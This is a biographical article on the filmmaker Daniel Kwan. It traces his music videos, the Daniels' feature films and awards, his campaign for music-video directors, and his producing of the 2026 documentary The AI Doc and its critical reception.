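# Daniel Kwan: from music videos and the Daniels to AI advocacy

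## Emerson College, music videos and Swiss Army Man, 2006 to 2019

Daniel Kwan (born 1988) is an American film director, screenwriter and producer. He and Daniel Scheinert, who work together as Daniels, wrote and directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, for which Kwan won three Academy Awards in 2023. Since about 2023 he has also worked publicly on artificial intelligence. He produced the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* and initiated the Creators Coalition on AI, a group that aims to set terms for the use of AI in creative work. Film directors have a stake in generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large amounts of existing work. That existing work, called training data, can include films and scripts. The unions that bargain with the studios for Hollywood directors, writers, actors and crew are known as the guilds.

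### Emerson and the first shorts

Kwan grew up in Westborough, Massachusetts, and finished high school there in 2006. He started at the University of Connecticut and considered accounting before transferring to Emerson College in Boston, according to Short of the Week's *How to Become Everywhere All at Once* (2023), a retrospective by a former Vimeo curator. In Emerson Today's *Alumni “Daniels” on Emerson, "Swiss Army Man," and What’s Ahead* (2016), Kwan recalled that he "could not connect with anyone" at Connecticut and finally felt he belonged at Emerson.

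He met Scheinert in a computer animation class, and they disliked each other. The teacher, John Craig Freeman, had asked the students what kind of films they wanted to make. Scheinert, an Alabaman who performed improvised comedy, gave a long answer that Kwan found arrogant. Kwan said he didn't know, which Scheinert took for laziness. Both men told the story to Boston.com for *How two Emerson grads made the weirdest movie of 2016* (2016), and Scheinert added that he changed his mind once he saw Kwan's work for the class. In Emerson Today's *‘Non-Conformist and Rule-Breaking’* (2023), Freeman described a project Scheinert made in their next animation course, about tiny dancing tigers that live in a cadaver's bloodstream and bring it back to life.

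Kwan and Scheinert began working together in the summer of 2009, when both were teaching assistants at a film camp for high school students at Harvard. (Emerson Today puts the camp after both had graduated, but Boston.com gives Kwan another year of college, which is probably right because he graduated in 2010.) After their shifts they shot their own films. The first was *Swingers*, a 55-second film they shot in a playground at three in the morning. A man on a swing gets stuck in mid-air, and a face switches when he comes loose. Kwan had never made live action. "My brain melted", he told Knight in *Stressed For Success*, a 2012 profile for the trade magazine shots, but the film came out better than either of them expected. Scheinert taught him live action, and Kwan taught Scheinert After Effects, a program for animating footage and combining separate shots into one image. They put *Swingers*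 online immediately, and Vimeo's curators picked it that December.

### Music videos from 2010

Their first music video was an unofficial one for "Underwear" by the Icelandic band FM Belfast. It had a budget of $30 and took five months. Scheinert had wanted Kwan only to dance in it and help with the effects, but by the end they were co-directing. "The more work I gave Kwan, the better the movie was getting," Scheinert told the filmmaking website No Film School (2014). Kwan interned at DreamWorks Animation by day and edited the video at night. He used After Effects because he did not know the usual editing software, so he timed the movements of real people as an animator would.

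Blogs picked up the result. By then DreamWorks had hired Kwan as a junior graphic designer, but about a month into the job an offer came from London to direct a video in New York, and he resigned. The pair then pitched constantly for seven or eight months and won nothing. They kept posting shorts, including *Dogboarding* (2011), in which skaters appear to ride on dogs. It passed two million views on Vimeo, and Saul Levitz, who commissioned videos for Columbia Records, bought it and set it to a song by Foster the People, a newly signed band. A colleague of Levitz then gave them $60,000 to make a video for Manchester Orchestra's "Simple Math", which won Video of the Year at the 2011 UK Music Video Awards.

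The Daniels made the video for Foster the People's "Houdini" shortly after "Simple Math", and it was released in April 2012. In it, the band has barely begun shooting a video when the set collapses and kills all three members, the day before a concert. The production team has the bodies stitched up and wired, and Diffuser's *Foster the People, ‘Houdini’* mentions the tangle of circuits under the singer's face. At the concert, men in the wings use remote controls to make the corpses perform a boy-band dance routine and fly, and the crowd is delighted. Afterwards the band lies dead on a couch backstage. Brown (2012), in *Foster The People 'Houdini' by DANIELS*, interpreted the video as a satire on a heartless music industry. The label held back the finished video for a year because the band's album was still selling.

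Kwan and Scheinert did the editing and visual effects themselves, according to the credits on IMVDb's *Foster The People 'Houdini' Music Video*. Using "Simple Math" as an example, they told Knight that their method in those years was to stage as much as they could in front of the camera, then cut out or mask whatever revealed the trick. Kwan compared it to making a messy collage. They received a Grammy nomination for "Houdini" in 2013.

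The Daniels had spent about a year away from music videos, writing a feature, by the time they made "Turn Down for What" for DJ Snake and Lil Jon. In the video, released in March 2014, a man's crotch starts to jerk uncontrollably to the beat of the dance track. He crashes through the floor into the apartment below, where a woman starts moving the same way. They keep falling through the building, spreading the compulsion to everyone they meet, until they land in a party. Kwan came up with the idea as a joke about exaggerated masculinity. In the original pitch, the dancers finally fell into a Taco Bell and ate tacos in time to the music, but the video's commissioner rejected that ending.

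Kwan plays the man. He did not want to, since he finds it hard to act and direct at once, but Scheinert argued that nobody else would do what the part required. The woman is Sunita Mani, a friend from college who belonged to a comedy dance troupe in New York. The shoot took two days in a Los Angeles warehouse, with a single room that the crew redressed three times to stand for different floors. Almost all the effects were physical, as the directors told No Film School:

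- Scheinert hid behind Kwan, or under a coffee table, and worked the front of his trousers with a stick.
- Mani hid behind an older actress and moved her breasts from inside the shirt with specially shaped gloves.
- The walls, the floors and a baseball bat were foam core and balsa wood, which broke easily. The coffee table that Kwan smashed was real.
- For the fall into the party they filmed the ceiling from below, and separately filmed Kwan jumping through tiles in front of a green screen. Zak Stoltz, a friend who did effects, joined the two shots with a false ceiling that he assembled from photographs.

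Kwan wore a protective cup and came away bruised by the edges of it.

The video was nominated for four MTV Video Music Awards that August and won Best Direction (Brown, 2014, *DANIELS, Emil Nava and Terry Richardson win at VMAs 2014*). In November it won Video of the Year at the UK Music Video Awards. It also received two Graphite Pencils from D&AD, the British design and advertising body, and was nominated for a Grammy in 2015.

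Much of the video's fame came from people sharing it. It had nearly 50 million views on YouTube by May 2014, including eight million from a single week, and more than 500 million two years later. The interviewer in VICE's *Meet the Man Behind Lil Jon & DJ Snake’s “Turn Down for What”* had shown it to his whole office and all his roommates. Kwan told him the Daniels had no idea it would become so popular. Kwan had also been reading the comments, where viewers worked out how the puppetry was done and argued, often crudely, about the race of the two leads. It is impossible to tell how much of the audience came for the song and how much for the visuals, which mattered later when Kwan asked who had earned what from the video.

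### Swiss Army Man

The feature they had been writing began when Kwan told Scheinert they needed to make a film about a man who rides a farting corpse across the ocean. They developed the script at the Sundance Institute's labs, workshops where new filmmakers get advice from experienced ones. Scheinert found the writing harder than the shoot. Kwan said they knew the film shouldn't work, and so "had to explore why it felt like such a bad idea".

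In *Swiss Army Man* (2016), Hank (Paul Dano) is alone on an island and about to hang himself when a body (Daniel Radcliffe) washes up. The body's gas propels it through the water, and Hank rides it to the mainland. On the way home, the body stores rainwater, its teeth chop wood, and its erections point the way like a compass. It also starts to speak and takes the name Manny. Manny remembers nothing about life, so Hank explains the world to him with props and sets built from rubbish. Manny keeps asking why people hide what their bodies do, and Hank has no good answer. Hank teaches him to love Sarah, a woman Hank used to photograph on the bus but never dared to speak to. When they reach her house, she is married and alarmed to see them. The police arrest Hank, and Manny's gas carries him back out to sea.

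The corpse in *Swiss Army Man* had precedents in Scheinert's tigers and in "Houdini". Asked about the connection in Sundance Institute's *The Filmmakers Behind ‘Swiss Army Man’ on Making Tarantino Cry*, Kwan said death is frightening and humour is people's only defence against it. He told Boston.com that the film's subject was taboo, and that critics who saw only "farting Harry Potter" had more or less proved his point.

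*Swiss Army Man* premiered in January 2016 at the Sundance Film Festival, where it won the Directing Award in the U.S. Dramatic competition. The judges praised "a remarkable film that brims with creativity, humor and deft insight", but The Playlist's *Sundance 2016 Award Winners* (2016) reported that it had the most walkouts of the festival and called the prize a kind of surprise. Cartoon Brew's *British Student Animation Dominates Sundance and Slamdance* (2016) was firmly in favour of the film and said it extended the language of internet filmmaking, music videos and animation to feature length. Those are broadly the fields in which its directors had learned their trade.

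The distributor A24 opened Swiss Army Man in three cinemas on June 24 and later showed it in at most 636. The film had a budget of $3 million and took $4.2 million in the United States and $5.8 million worldwide, according to The Numbers, a box-office database. Because cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, this was not a commercial success, but the film found a lasting cult audience. Kwan and Scheinert were "basically broke" while they promoted it, Short of the Week reports. That summer they pitched for a Nike advertisement without much hope and got the job. The advertisement was two and a half minutes long and had two to three times the budget of their feature.

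Kwan and Scheinert had also directed television comedy since 2013, including episodes of *Childrens Hospital* and *NTSF:SD:SUV::*. In 2019 Kwan directed an episode of the superhero series *Legion* on his own, and Scheinert's solo feature, *The Death of Dick Long*, premiered at Sundance.

### We Direct Music Videos

Working in film and television let Kwan compare them with music videos. On Labor Day 2018 he published a long Twitter thread about the pay for "Turn Down for What". He wrote that he and Scheinert had spent two months conceiving, directing, editing, performing in and working on the effects for the video, and had made $1,000 to $2,000 each, or about $4 an hour. Two months of forty-hour weeks is about 350 hours, which is consistent with his hourly figure. In a later interview with Free the Work, an organisation for under-represented filmmakers, Maegan Houang, a director who joined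 him, remembered the thread as describing one month's work and $1,000 each. Kwan estimated that the video, which then had close to 800 million views, had earned between $200,000 and $3.2 million in advertising revenue. The directors received none of it, though the range is too wide to determine what a fair share would have been.

Other directors answered with similar stories, and that autumn Kwan founded We Direct Music Videos (WDMV) with about ten volunteers, his earliest known effort to organise fellow filmmakers. These directors mostly worked without a union, because union terms applied only to videos with budgets above about $250,000. Of the videos WDMV surveyed, 80 per cent had budgets averaging under $35,000, according to shots' *WDMV advocates for the fair treatment of music video directors* (2019). The group said it wanted respect, transparency and less free work.

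WDMV started with pitching, which nearly all of the 100 to 200 directors at a meeting at Prettybird, Kwan's production company, complained about. A label would send one song to dozens of directors, each of whom might spend days on an unpaid illustrated proposal and often never hear back. Under the guidelines WDMV published in July 2019, directors first send a single page. The artist then chooses up to five directors and talks to them before asking for full proposals. Directors learn who else is competing, and those who lose get an answer and keep the rights to their ideas. WDMV also recommended that a third of the directors at the first stage come from marginalised communities.

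The campaign deliberately put off the issue of pay. Earlier campaigns had fallen apart as soon as they raised residuals, the payments that creators receive when their work is reused, and Houang told Shift Media's *No Respect* (2019) that people "close doors" when the talk turns to money. Kwan approached the subject indirectly, proposing in Promonews' *We've normalised so many bad practices* (2019) to calculate a "Music Video Subsidy", the difference between what a video cost and what it would have cost at fair rates for everyone. He argued that directors and crews had been donating that difference for decades and that labels should at least see the number. He called himself a pragmatist and expected long lulls, since the volunteers had to go back to paid work.

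More than 1,600 people and companies pledged support within two weeks, including the director Spike Jonze and the American arm of the record company BMG. Pledging took little effort, though, and WDMV had no way to enforce the pledges. Dilly Gent, a veteran commissioner who advised the group, told Shift Media that the industry would change if every director followed the guidelines, but that a director with rent to pay would find it very hard to send only a paragraph. The guidelines did have some effect. Creative Commission, a platform where artists advertise for directors, bars free pitching and cites them as the reason. Kwan told Booooooom TV that "creative labor isn't seen as labor", whether the worker is a photographer or a graphic designer, and he hoped that people in other creative trades would band together in the same way.

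## Everything Everywhere All at Once, the 2023 Oscars and the films since

The Daniels began writing their second feature together at the end of 2016, a few months after *Swiss Army Man* reached cinemas. Since about 2010, they had been interested in the multiverse, the idea that many universes exist side by side. Ross McElwee's documentary *Sherman's March* had introduced them to modal realism, the philosophical theory that every possible world is as real as our own. Kwan found the second season of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* painful because it already contained ideas the pair had thought were original, and he stopped watching the show while they wrote.

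The Daniels wrote the lead for Jackie Chan, then rewrote it for Michelle Yeoh because they decided audiences would relate better to the story's marriage if the hero were the wife. In early drafts the main character had undiagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Kwan read about the condition for the script and learned that he had it himself.

### The story

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* follows Evelyn Wang (Yeoh), a Chinese immigrant who runs a failing laundromat in Simi Valley, California. The IRS is auditing her. Her husband Waymond (Ke Huy Quan) is trying to give her divorce papers, mainly to get her to talk about their marriage. Their daughter Joy (Stephanie Hsu) is depressed. Evelyn is reluctant to accept Joy's girlfriend, Becky, and has not told her own strict father that the two are a couple.

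At the tax office, a Waymond from another universe takes over the body of Evelyn's husband. He tells her that every choice creates a new universe, and that people in his have learned to "verse-jump", borrowing the memories and skills of another version of themselves by doing something sufficiently bizarre and unlikely. The Evelyn who invented the technique pushed her daughter, Joy, too far with it, and Joy's mind splintered. Now known as Jobu Tupaki, that Joy experiences all universes at once and has made a giant bagel that behaves like a black hole and could destroy everything. Kwan has said the bagel started as a throwaway joke about the American "everything bagel", which comes with many toppings.

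The visiting Waymond has chosen this Evelyn because she is the greatest failure of all the Evelyns, and so has the most unused potential. She borrows kung fu from a version of herself who became a film star and fights Jobu's followers through the office building. In another universe she is a chef. In one where life never arose, she and her daughter are two rocks on a cliff.

Jobu turns out to have been looking for an Evelyn who can see, as she does, that nothing matters, so that they can enter the bagel and die together. Evelyn adopts this view for a while and is cruel to people in all her lives. Then her own Waymond pleads with everyone to stop fighting and be kind, even when life makes no sense, and she takes his advice. She disarms her attackers by finding out what would make each of them happy. At home she makes peace with Waymond and tells her father who Becky is. Joy asks her mother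 to let her go. Evelyn answers that she could be anywhere in the multiverse and would still want to be with her, and the family pulls Jobu back from the bagel. When they later return to the tax office to file again, Evelyn's attention wanders to her other lives before she brings it back.

Kwan traced the film to "information overload". In Writing Studio's *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, he said people blamed covid for "empathy fatigue", but he thought it had set in earlier because there was "too much to care about and everyone's lost the thread". The last step in finding the story was to make it about empathy amid that chaos. Evelyn's story roughly follows this idea, as she takes in far more than she can handle and has to decide whom to pay attention to.

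Scheinert made the most direct connection to the internet. He told the director Edgar Wright, in remarks that indielife reposted, that nobody in the film looks at social media but that it is "totally a reaction to that", and that Joy is like someone who grew up online. On the blog of the retailer Zavvi, the Daniels described scrolling past 20 contradictory genres, tones and jokes, more than human brains have evolved to process. In /Film's *The Daniels Know That Being On The Internet Is Like Everything Everywhere*, they added that stories were failing to keep up. These remarks all concern the internet as people already used it. The film has no AI in its plot, and Kwan did not present it as a warning about AI.

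### How the Daniels made it

The Daniels produced the film with Mike Larocca, their regular producer Jonathan Wang, and the brothers Anthony and Joe Russo, who directed two of Marvel's *Avengers* films. Estimates of the budget run from $14 million to $25 million, at least four times what *Swiss Army Man* cost but little for a film with this many fights and locations. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Matt Damon in Talks to Star in Untitled Project From The Daniels*, the Daniels and Wang said the film would have been "utterly impossible" without California's tax credit, which refunds part of what a production spends in the state.

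Kwan called casting one of the hardest parts of making the film, because studios asked whether the pair should try white actors or others who might bring in more money. Ke Huy Quan, a child star of the 1980s, had given up acting for lack of roles. The Daniels thought of him after seeing a joke online that the politician Andrew Yang looked like a grown-up version of Quan's character from *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. Hsu replaced the comedian Awkwafina in January 2020, and filming ran from that month to March. Sunita Mani, Kwan's partner in "Turn Down for What", appears in a musical that Evelyn watches on television.

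The Daniels turned to friends instead of a studio for the visual effects. The credits list only seven people for effects, according to Digital Trends. Their supervisor, Zak Stoltz, had built the false ceiling for "Turn Down for What" but had never supervised a feature. He and his colleagues made nearly 500 shots in a year and a half. A Marvel film has thousands of shots and several hundred artists, according to the trade magazine VFX Voice. The team used puppets and ordinary commercial and free software, including After Effects, according to School of Motion, which teaches animation. The Daniels had picked a close group who could have fun and experiment together, although some people doubted that such a team could manage a feature.

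One member of that team, Evan Halleck, did use a machine-learning tool. According to MovieMaker, he told Variety that he had removed the background in the rock scene with a "green screen" tool from Runway, a company that sells AI software for video. The tool does rotoscoping, which means tracing the outline of a moving object in every frame so that an editor can separate it from the background. Artists usually do this by hand, which is slow. On a promotional page published by Amazon, whose cloud service Runway uses, Runway said the tool gave Halleck a clean cut of the rocks as sand and dust moved around them, and reduced days of work to minutes.

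In August 2023, Fortune (2023) went further, writing that tight deadlines had led the effects team to rely on AI tools. It put this directly after an explanation of diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. That is misleading, because Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, five months after the film, and a rotoscoping tool cuts out existing footage without generating anything new. Scheinert, Stoltz and three other members of the effects team all denied that the film leaned heavily on AI. Stoltz cited the sequence in which Evelyn flashes through dozens of universes, which they had made one image at a time, and told MovieMaker that "someone used a roto tool for, like, one shot". Halleck himself said he used the tool, but there is no good evidence that the film depended on it, and the figure for the time saved comes from Runway, which had a product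 to sell.

### Release and awards

The film opened the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, on March 11, 2022. A24 released it in a few American cinemas on March 25 and across the country on April 8. The film grossed about $143 million worldwide, nearly 25 times as much as *Swiss Army Man* and more than any earlier A24 film. During this run, Kwan first met Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology.

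The film received 11 Academy Award nominations, more than any other that year, and won seven awards at the ceremony in March 2023. Kwan shared three of them:

- Best Picture, with Scheinert and Wang
- Best Director, with Scheinert
- Best Original Screenplay, with Scheinert

The other four Oscars went to Yeoh, Quan and Jamie Lee Curtis for acting, and to Paul Rogers for editing. The directors' and writers' guilds had already given the Daniels their top film prizes, and the actors' guild had given the film a record four awards. But at the BAFTAs, the British film awards, the Daniels lost in all three categories in which they won Oscars.

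Accepting the directing award, Kwan said that genius emerges from the collective, not from individuals like the two men on the stage. He called everyone a product of their context and described his own. His father had loved films because he needed to escape from the world, and his mother had wanted to be a dancer, actor and singer but could not afford that life. When the film won Best Picture, he said one of the best things people can do for each other is give shelter from the chaos of the world, and he thanked the storytellers who had done that for him. He also said that night that he worried the world was changing faster than its stories, since films take years to make and the internet moves in milliseconds. The remark about genius fits his earlier complaint that people do not see creative work as labour, but Oscar winners often thank their colleagues, so it would be wrong to read too much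 into it.

### The Universal deal and the next feature

In 2022 the Daniels signed a five-year film deal with Universal Pictures and an agreement that gives A24 the first look at their television projects. Kwan, Scheinert and Wang work at Universal under the name Playgrounds. Universal's specialty label, Focus Features, released *The AI Doc*, which Kwan and Wang produced. In June 2025 the trade press reported that the Daniels would also produce a comedy for Universal written by Paul Dano, the star of *Swiss Army Man*.

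The Daniels have directed little since the Oscars. Their one television credit is an episode of *Star Wars: Skeleton Crew* (2024), a Disney series about children lost in space trying to get home. In the episode, "Can't Say I Remember No At Attin", the children land on a planet that looks like their own after a long war.

Their next feature has taken much longer than Universal planned. In February 2024 the studio scheduled it for June 12, 2026, but in 2025 it gave that date to a Steven Spielberg film. World of Reel, a film blog, mentioned rumours of a creative overhaul, and Kwan confirmed that he and Scheinert had adjusted the script as the world kept changing. In March 2026, *Universal sets LA summer production start on Ryan Gosling, Daniels event film* (Kay, 2026) reported a new date of November 19, 2027. If Universal keeps to it, the film will come out more than five and a half years after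 *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, an example of the slowness Kwan had complained about at the Oscars.

Ryan Gosling was going to star, but he left within weeks because of a scheduling conflict, and Matt Damon entered talks to replace him that spring. By July the cast also included Sandra Oh, Charles Melton, Sean Kaufman, Michael Gandolfini and the British singer PinkPantheress, who had not acted in a film before. McCartney (2026), in *PinkPantheress to Make Feature Film Debut Opposite Matt Damon*, also listed the young actors Silvia Dionicio, Jackson Kelly, Kerrice Brooks and Thalia Dudek. The film still had no public title then.

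The film has a much larger budget than anything the Daniels have directed before. TheWrap reported that California approved a tax credit of $20.8 million on $106 million of qualified spending. The full budget must be higher, because the state does not count the pay of stars, writers and directors. Dark Horizons' *Damon To Lead The Daniels’ $150M Sci-Fi Film* put it at $150 million, which would be at least six times the cost of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The Daniels and Wang welcomed the credit as a chance to create jobs in Los Angeles, where they live and many of their collaborators work.

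Shooting had begun there by September 2, 2026, when photographers caught Damon in a black sleeveless shirt among performers in red jumpsuits and futuristic headgear. TMZ's *Matt Damon Suits Up for 'Thasnagar' as Filming Begins in Los Angeles* (2026) gave the working title as *Thasnagar*. The costumes fit reports that the film borrows from tokusatsu, the Japanese tradition of live-action films and series with costumed heroes, monsters and many practical effects. According to TMZ, the story moves between the 1980s and the present and deals with time travel and climate change, and the crew planned to turn a college campus into a set. Universal has kept the plot secret, so these details are less certain than the cast and the date. Kwan has said little about the film, but at South by Southwest in March 2026 he called it "very existential" and also a "fun sci-fi, action comedy".

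## How Kwan came to AI and produced The AI Doc, 2020 to 2026

Kwan's concern about AI grew out of his earlier concern about social media. Recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see online, had helped make "Turn Down for What" famous, but he came to feel that they also stood between him and his audience. In an interview at South by Southwest (SXSW) in March 2026 for Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, he said that technology was making a storyteller's job harder and that he was going to be "in constant competition" with it.

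The worry became more urgent when Kwan saw *The Social Dilemma* (2020), Jeff Orlowski's Netflix documentary about the harm social media does, particularly to young people. Tristan Harris, who appears in it, impressed him. Harris joined Google when it bought his start-up, Apture, in 2011, and later left to set up the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin. He argues that social media companies make more money when their users are hooked and angry, so their algorithms end up promoting whatever keeps users that way, even if the engineers meant no harm. Kwan told Den of Geek that social media was "sort of like the baby AI" and had led him directly to the larger subject.

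He and Wang described the meetings that followed in *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of the podcast during the pandemic and got in touch with Raskin. During the run of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the filmmakers met with Harris and Raskin. Wang had thought of this as an ordinary Hollywood meeting, in which fans get to talk to someone they admire, but the conversation turned to AI.

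After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Harris and Raskin contacted the filmmakers again and asked what they knew about large language models, the systems behind such chatbots. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview by the film's distributor, Focus Features, Kwan dated this to the week after the Oscars, in March 2023. Wang remembered Kwan telling him, "I hope they're not asking us to help save the world." About a year earlier, Kwan had read an essay on language models by the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn and found the models interesting but flawed. In 2023 he was alarmed that companies were releasing the technology quickly and nobody had a plan.

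The two accounts differ in emphasis. Kwan told Den of Geek that he realised AI was bigger than him and that he needed to make a documentary. In the podcast account, Harris and Raskin came to him, and he recalled that the team did not know at first whether to make a documentary or a fictional film. Both accounts date from three years later, when he was promoting the film, and Harris was present both times. Kwan also told Focus Features that Harris and Raskin had approached him, so that part is well supported.

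### Making the film

Kwan then recruited his friends. He phoned Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on *The Daily Show*, and sent him *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Raskin. Kwan explained that social media companies had competed for people's attention and that AI companies would compete for intimacy. He also approached Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny* on the same night the Daniels won theirs. The two teams had met on the awards circuit. Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Roher told the Sundance audience his first answer was an obscene no. Roher then gave in and brought on his friend Charlie Tyrell, who makes short documentaries with stop-motion animation, to co-direct.

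Harris remembered the producers planning to finish in about nine months, though one of the editors said in Boris FX's *The AI Doc* that the plan was about a year. The film took two and a half years. Tremper had signed on for five or six weeks, he said in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*. The producers initially wanted to release the first film on the subject, but every shortcut left out something important or risked alienating a whole group of people. The news also kept changing as they worked. They decided to focus on what would still be true in six months or six years, such as how companies build the models and what economic and political pressures drive them.

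Getting people to talk was slow. Three weeks after the 2023 Oscars, Tremper emailed more than 80 leading figures in the industry and received six replies, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Those six helped him reach others. The team eventually interviewed more than 40 people on camera, which produced 3,300 pages of transcripts, and Tremper held background conversations with over 100. He also found confidential sources among current or former employees of every major AI lab. He asked each interviewee how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some said by making it about killer robots, and others said by ignoring the possibility that the talk was all hype to raise share prices. Reviewers later criticized the film for faults similar to both.

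Three of the five chief executives the team wanted appeared in the film: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed but never showed up, according to Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. Altman turned down the director of another documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, who made a "Sam Bot" the protagonist instead, according to Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*.

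Kwan was one of five producers, with Wang, Tremper, Diane Becker and Shane Boris. He told Focus Features that he was "mostly a creative producer" whose job was to make sure everyone felt heard, while others arranged crews and flights. Roher conducted the interviews and Tyrell shaped the material off camera. Roher told TheWrap that at times as many as 12 people were directing, producing and editing at once, so the film's arguments can't all be attributed to Kwan.

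Kwan wanted the film to look handmade, unlike the usual technology documentary. The directors gave it that look with Roher's painted notebooks and Tyrell's animation. On a video call, Roher suggested on impulse that they tell the story through the baby he and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, were expecting. Tyrell was about to become a father too, and the two babies were born a week apart. Kwan liked the parallel with humanity, which he thought was also bringing something new into the world without knowing how it would turn out.

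### From fear to hope and back

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* runs for 104 minutes and follows the order in which Wang said the filmmakers had reacted to AI: it is terrible, it is wonderful, it is both, and now what? Roher first asks experts how the technology works and soon hears that it could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of this, speaks of humanity's "abrupt extermination". Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think their children "won't see high school". Roher goes home and tells all this to Lindy, who is now pregnant, and she tells him to find some hope.

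Roher turns to optimists, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. They promise a personal tutor for every child and much longer lives, and one of them says there has never been a better time to have a baby. But Roher cannot find a way to keep the benefits without the dangers. Harris said on the podcast that this is hard partly because a new cancer drug does nothing to stop a biological weapon, but a biological weapon could destroy the society that would have used the drug.

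Roher then goes to the chief executives, who do not reassure him. Altman calmly mentions that he is expecting a child too. The last part suggests ways for viewers to get involved and ends with a call to action from Harris and a code linking to a website. In Hershberg's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, Roher quoted a line that Lindy speaks in the film: "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." Roher told the Associated Press that an apocaloptimist believes in the apocalypse and the good future "at the same time", and thinks people can still steer towards the good one.

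This sequence is partly a product of the editing. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) points out that many clips in the third part come from interviews viewers have already seen. Roher's changes of mind may be genuine, but he did not meet his interviewees in the order they appear.

### Kwan's argument

Around the release, Kwan talked mostly about power and about how people would respond to AI. He told Den of Geek that the public should not trust the big technology companies "as they stand right now". He said they had broken their social contract by using the world as a playground to gather more power and resources. He accepted that many of their engineers had the best intentions, but he blamed the incentives, which were "taking a neutral technology and turning it into an extractive one".

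The technology may not start out neutral. Emily M. Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, and her co-author Decca Muldowney say that image and video generators work only because their makers built them from huge collections of largely stolen pictures and footage. If they are right, the taking happens while a company trains the model, before anyone decides how to sell it, and better incentives for using the finished model would come too late to prevent it. Kwan's examples of good AI avoid this problem because they are narrow. He praised Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, for using algorithms to find points on which citizens agreed, so that they and their lawmakers built enough trust to tackle harder questions.

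His second theme was polarisation. He had taken from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a guest on the Center's podcast, the idea that people cannot solve any of their large crises until they learn to communicate and coordinate. Kwan argued that if AI becomes another subject on which left and right automatically disagree, the result will be gridlock, in which only the people with money and influence get what they want. "So while we're fighting, they're winning," he told Den of Geek. He saw an opening in the United States because voters on both sides wanted something done.

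Kwan offered no example of an AI measure that polarisation had blocked, so this was more a warning than a finding. The opposite risk is that a coalition that includes the companies may settle for whatever they can accept. At SXSW he said conflict was necessary for new ideas and asked for arguments in good faith, according to No Film School's *Daniel Kwan Spent 3 Years Staring into the AI Abyss* (2026). The only division that mattered to him was between people who wanted to work together and those who did not.

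Kwan wants to avoid what he calls the default path. If nobody coordinates, he expects the companies to keep racing each other and set the terms for everyone else. Raskin and Wang use the phrase too, and Raskin calls the path "anti-human". Kwan said on the podcast that he hoped viewers would leave the film certain of only one thing, that the default path "is not the one we want". In the Mashable interview that Puchko (2026) introduced in *'The AI Doc' producer Daniel Kwan on the future*, he said the time to be on the fence about AI was over.

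Kwan speaks about extinction far less than some of the people in the film. Harris told the Associated Press that everyone faced the risk within a "single-digit number of years". Kwan said on the podcast that he was not claiming the worst cases were inevitable, and in these interviews he gave neither a date nor a probability. At SXSW he said people would inevitably lose the future they had expected to live in, and he thought they would have to grieve for it together. He also said that nuclear war has one obvious worst case that a director can show, while AI touches so much that "you could make a million movies" about it. He must take catastrophe seriously, since he helped make a film that begins with it, but the dangers he himself described were mainly social and political.

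### Release and reviews

The film premiered at Sundance on January 27, 2026, in the same theatre as *The Social Dilemma* six years earlier. Raskin said people in the audience cried, laughed and gasped. The team also showed it to high school students in Salt Lake City, and Kwan was pleased that one heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he used the chatbot. On March 15, Kwan, Tremper and Becker discussed the film at SXSW in a session that Puchko moderated. SXSW's listing, *The AI Panel* (2026), described the team as Academy Award-winning. No Film School's report on the session wrongly applied those words to the film itself, which has not won an Oscar and had not yet opened in cinemas.

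Focus Features released the film across the United States on March 27. It has taken about $1.3 million in cinemas, less than a quarter of what *Swiss Army Man* made, or little more than 100,000 people at normal ticket prices. That excludes viewers on Peacock, where it is now streaming. Harris and Raskin had hoped for something like *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched in one night. It left President Reagan "greatly depressed". The Center has also built a campaign around the documentary, with a discussion guide and seven principles, including safety testing before release and international limits on AI, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*. Roher and Tyrell were still promoting the film in October, when they appeared on RadioWest's *Worried About AI?* (2026) on the day of a screening in Utah.

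By October, 86 per cent of the film's 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, though its Metacritic average was a more moderate 65 out of 100, from ten critics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, called it "a brilliant piece of work" in *Movie Review*. Tallerico praised the personal approach but wanted Roher to ask who would get the tutors and doctors that the optimists promised, since rich people control the technology.

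The harshest critics agreed that Roher lets his interviewees say too much unchallenged, but disagreed about who benefits:

- TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objected that the film gives the chief executives as much credence as their critics without confronting their enormous financial interest in the answer.
- Muldowney and Bender called it hype of the "doomer-booster" kind. In their view, people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do. They cited a speaker who says, without challenge, that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe.
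- Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike*, blamed "too much access and not enough thought".
- Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film makes people with extreme views on AI risk look like ordinary experts.

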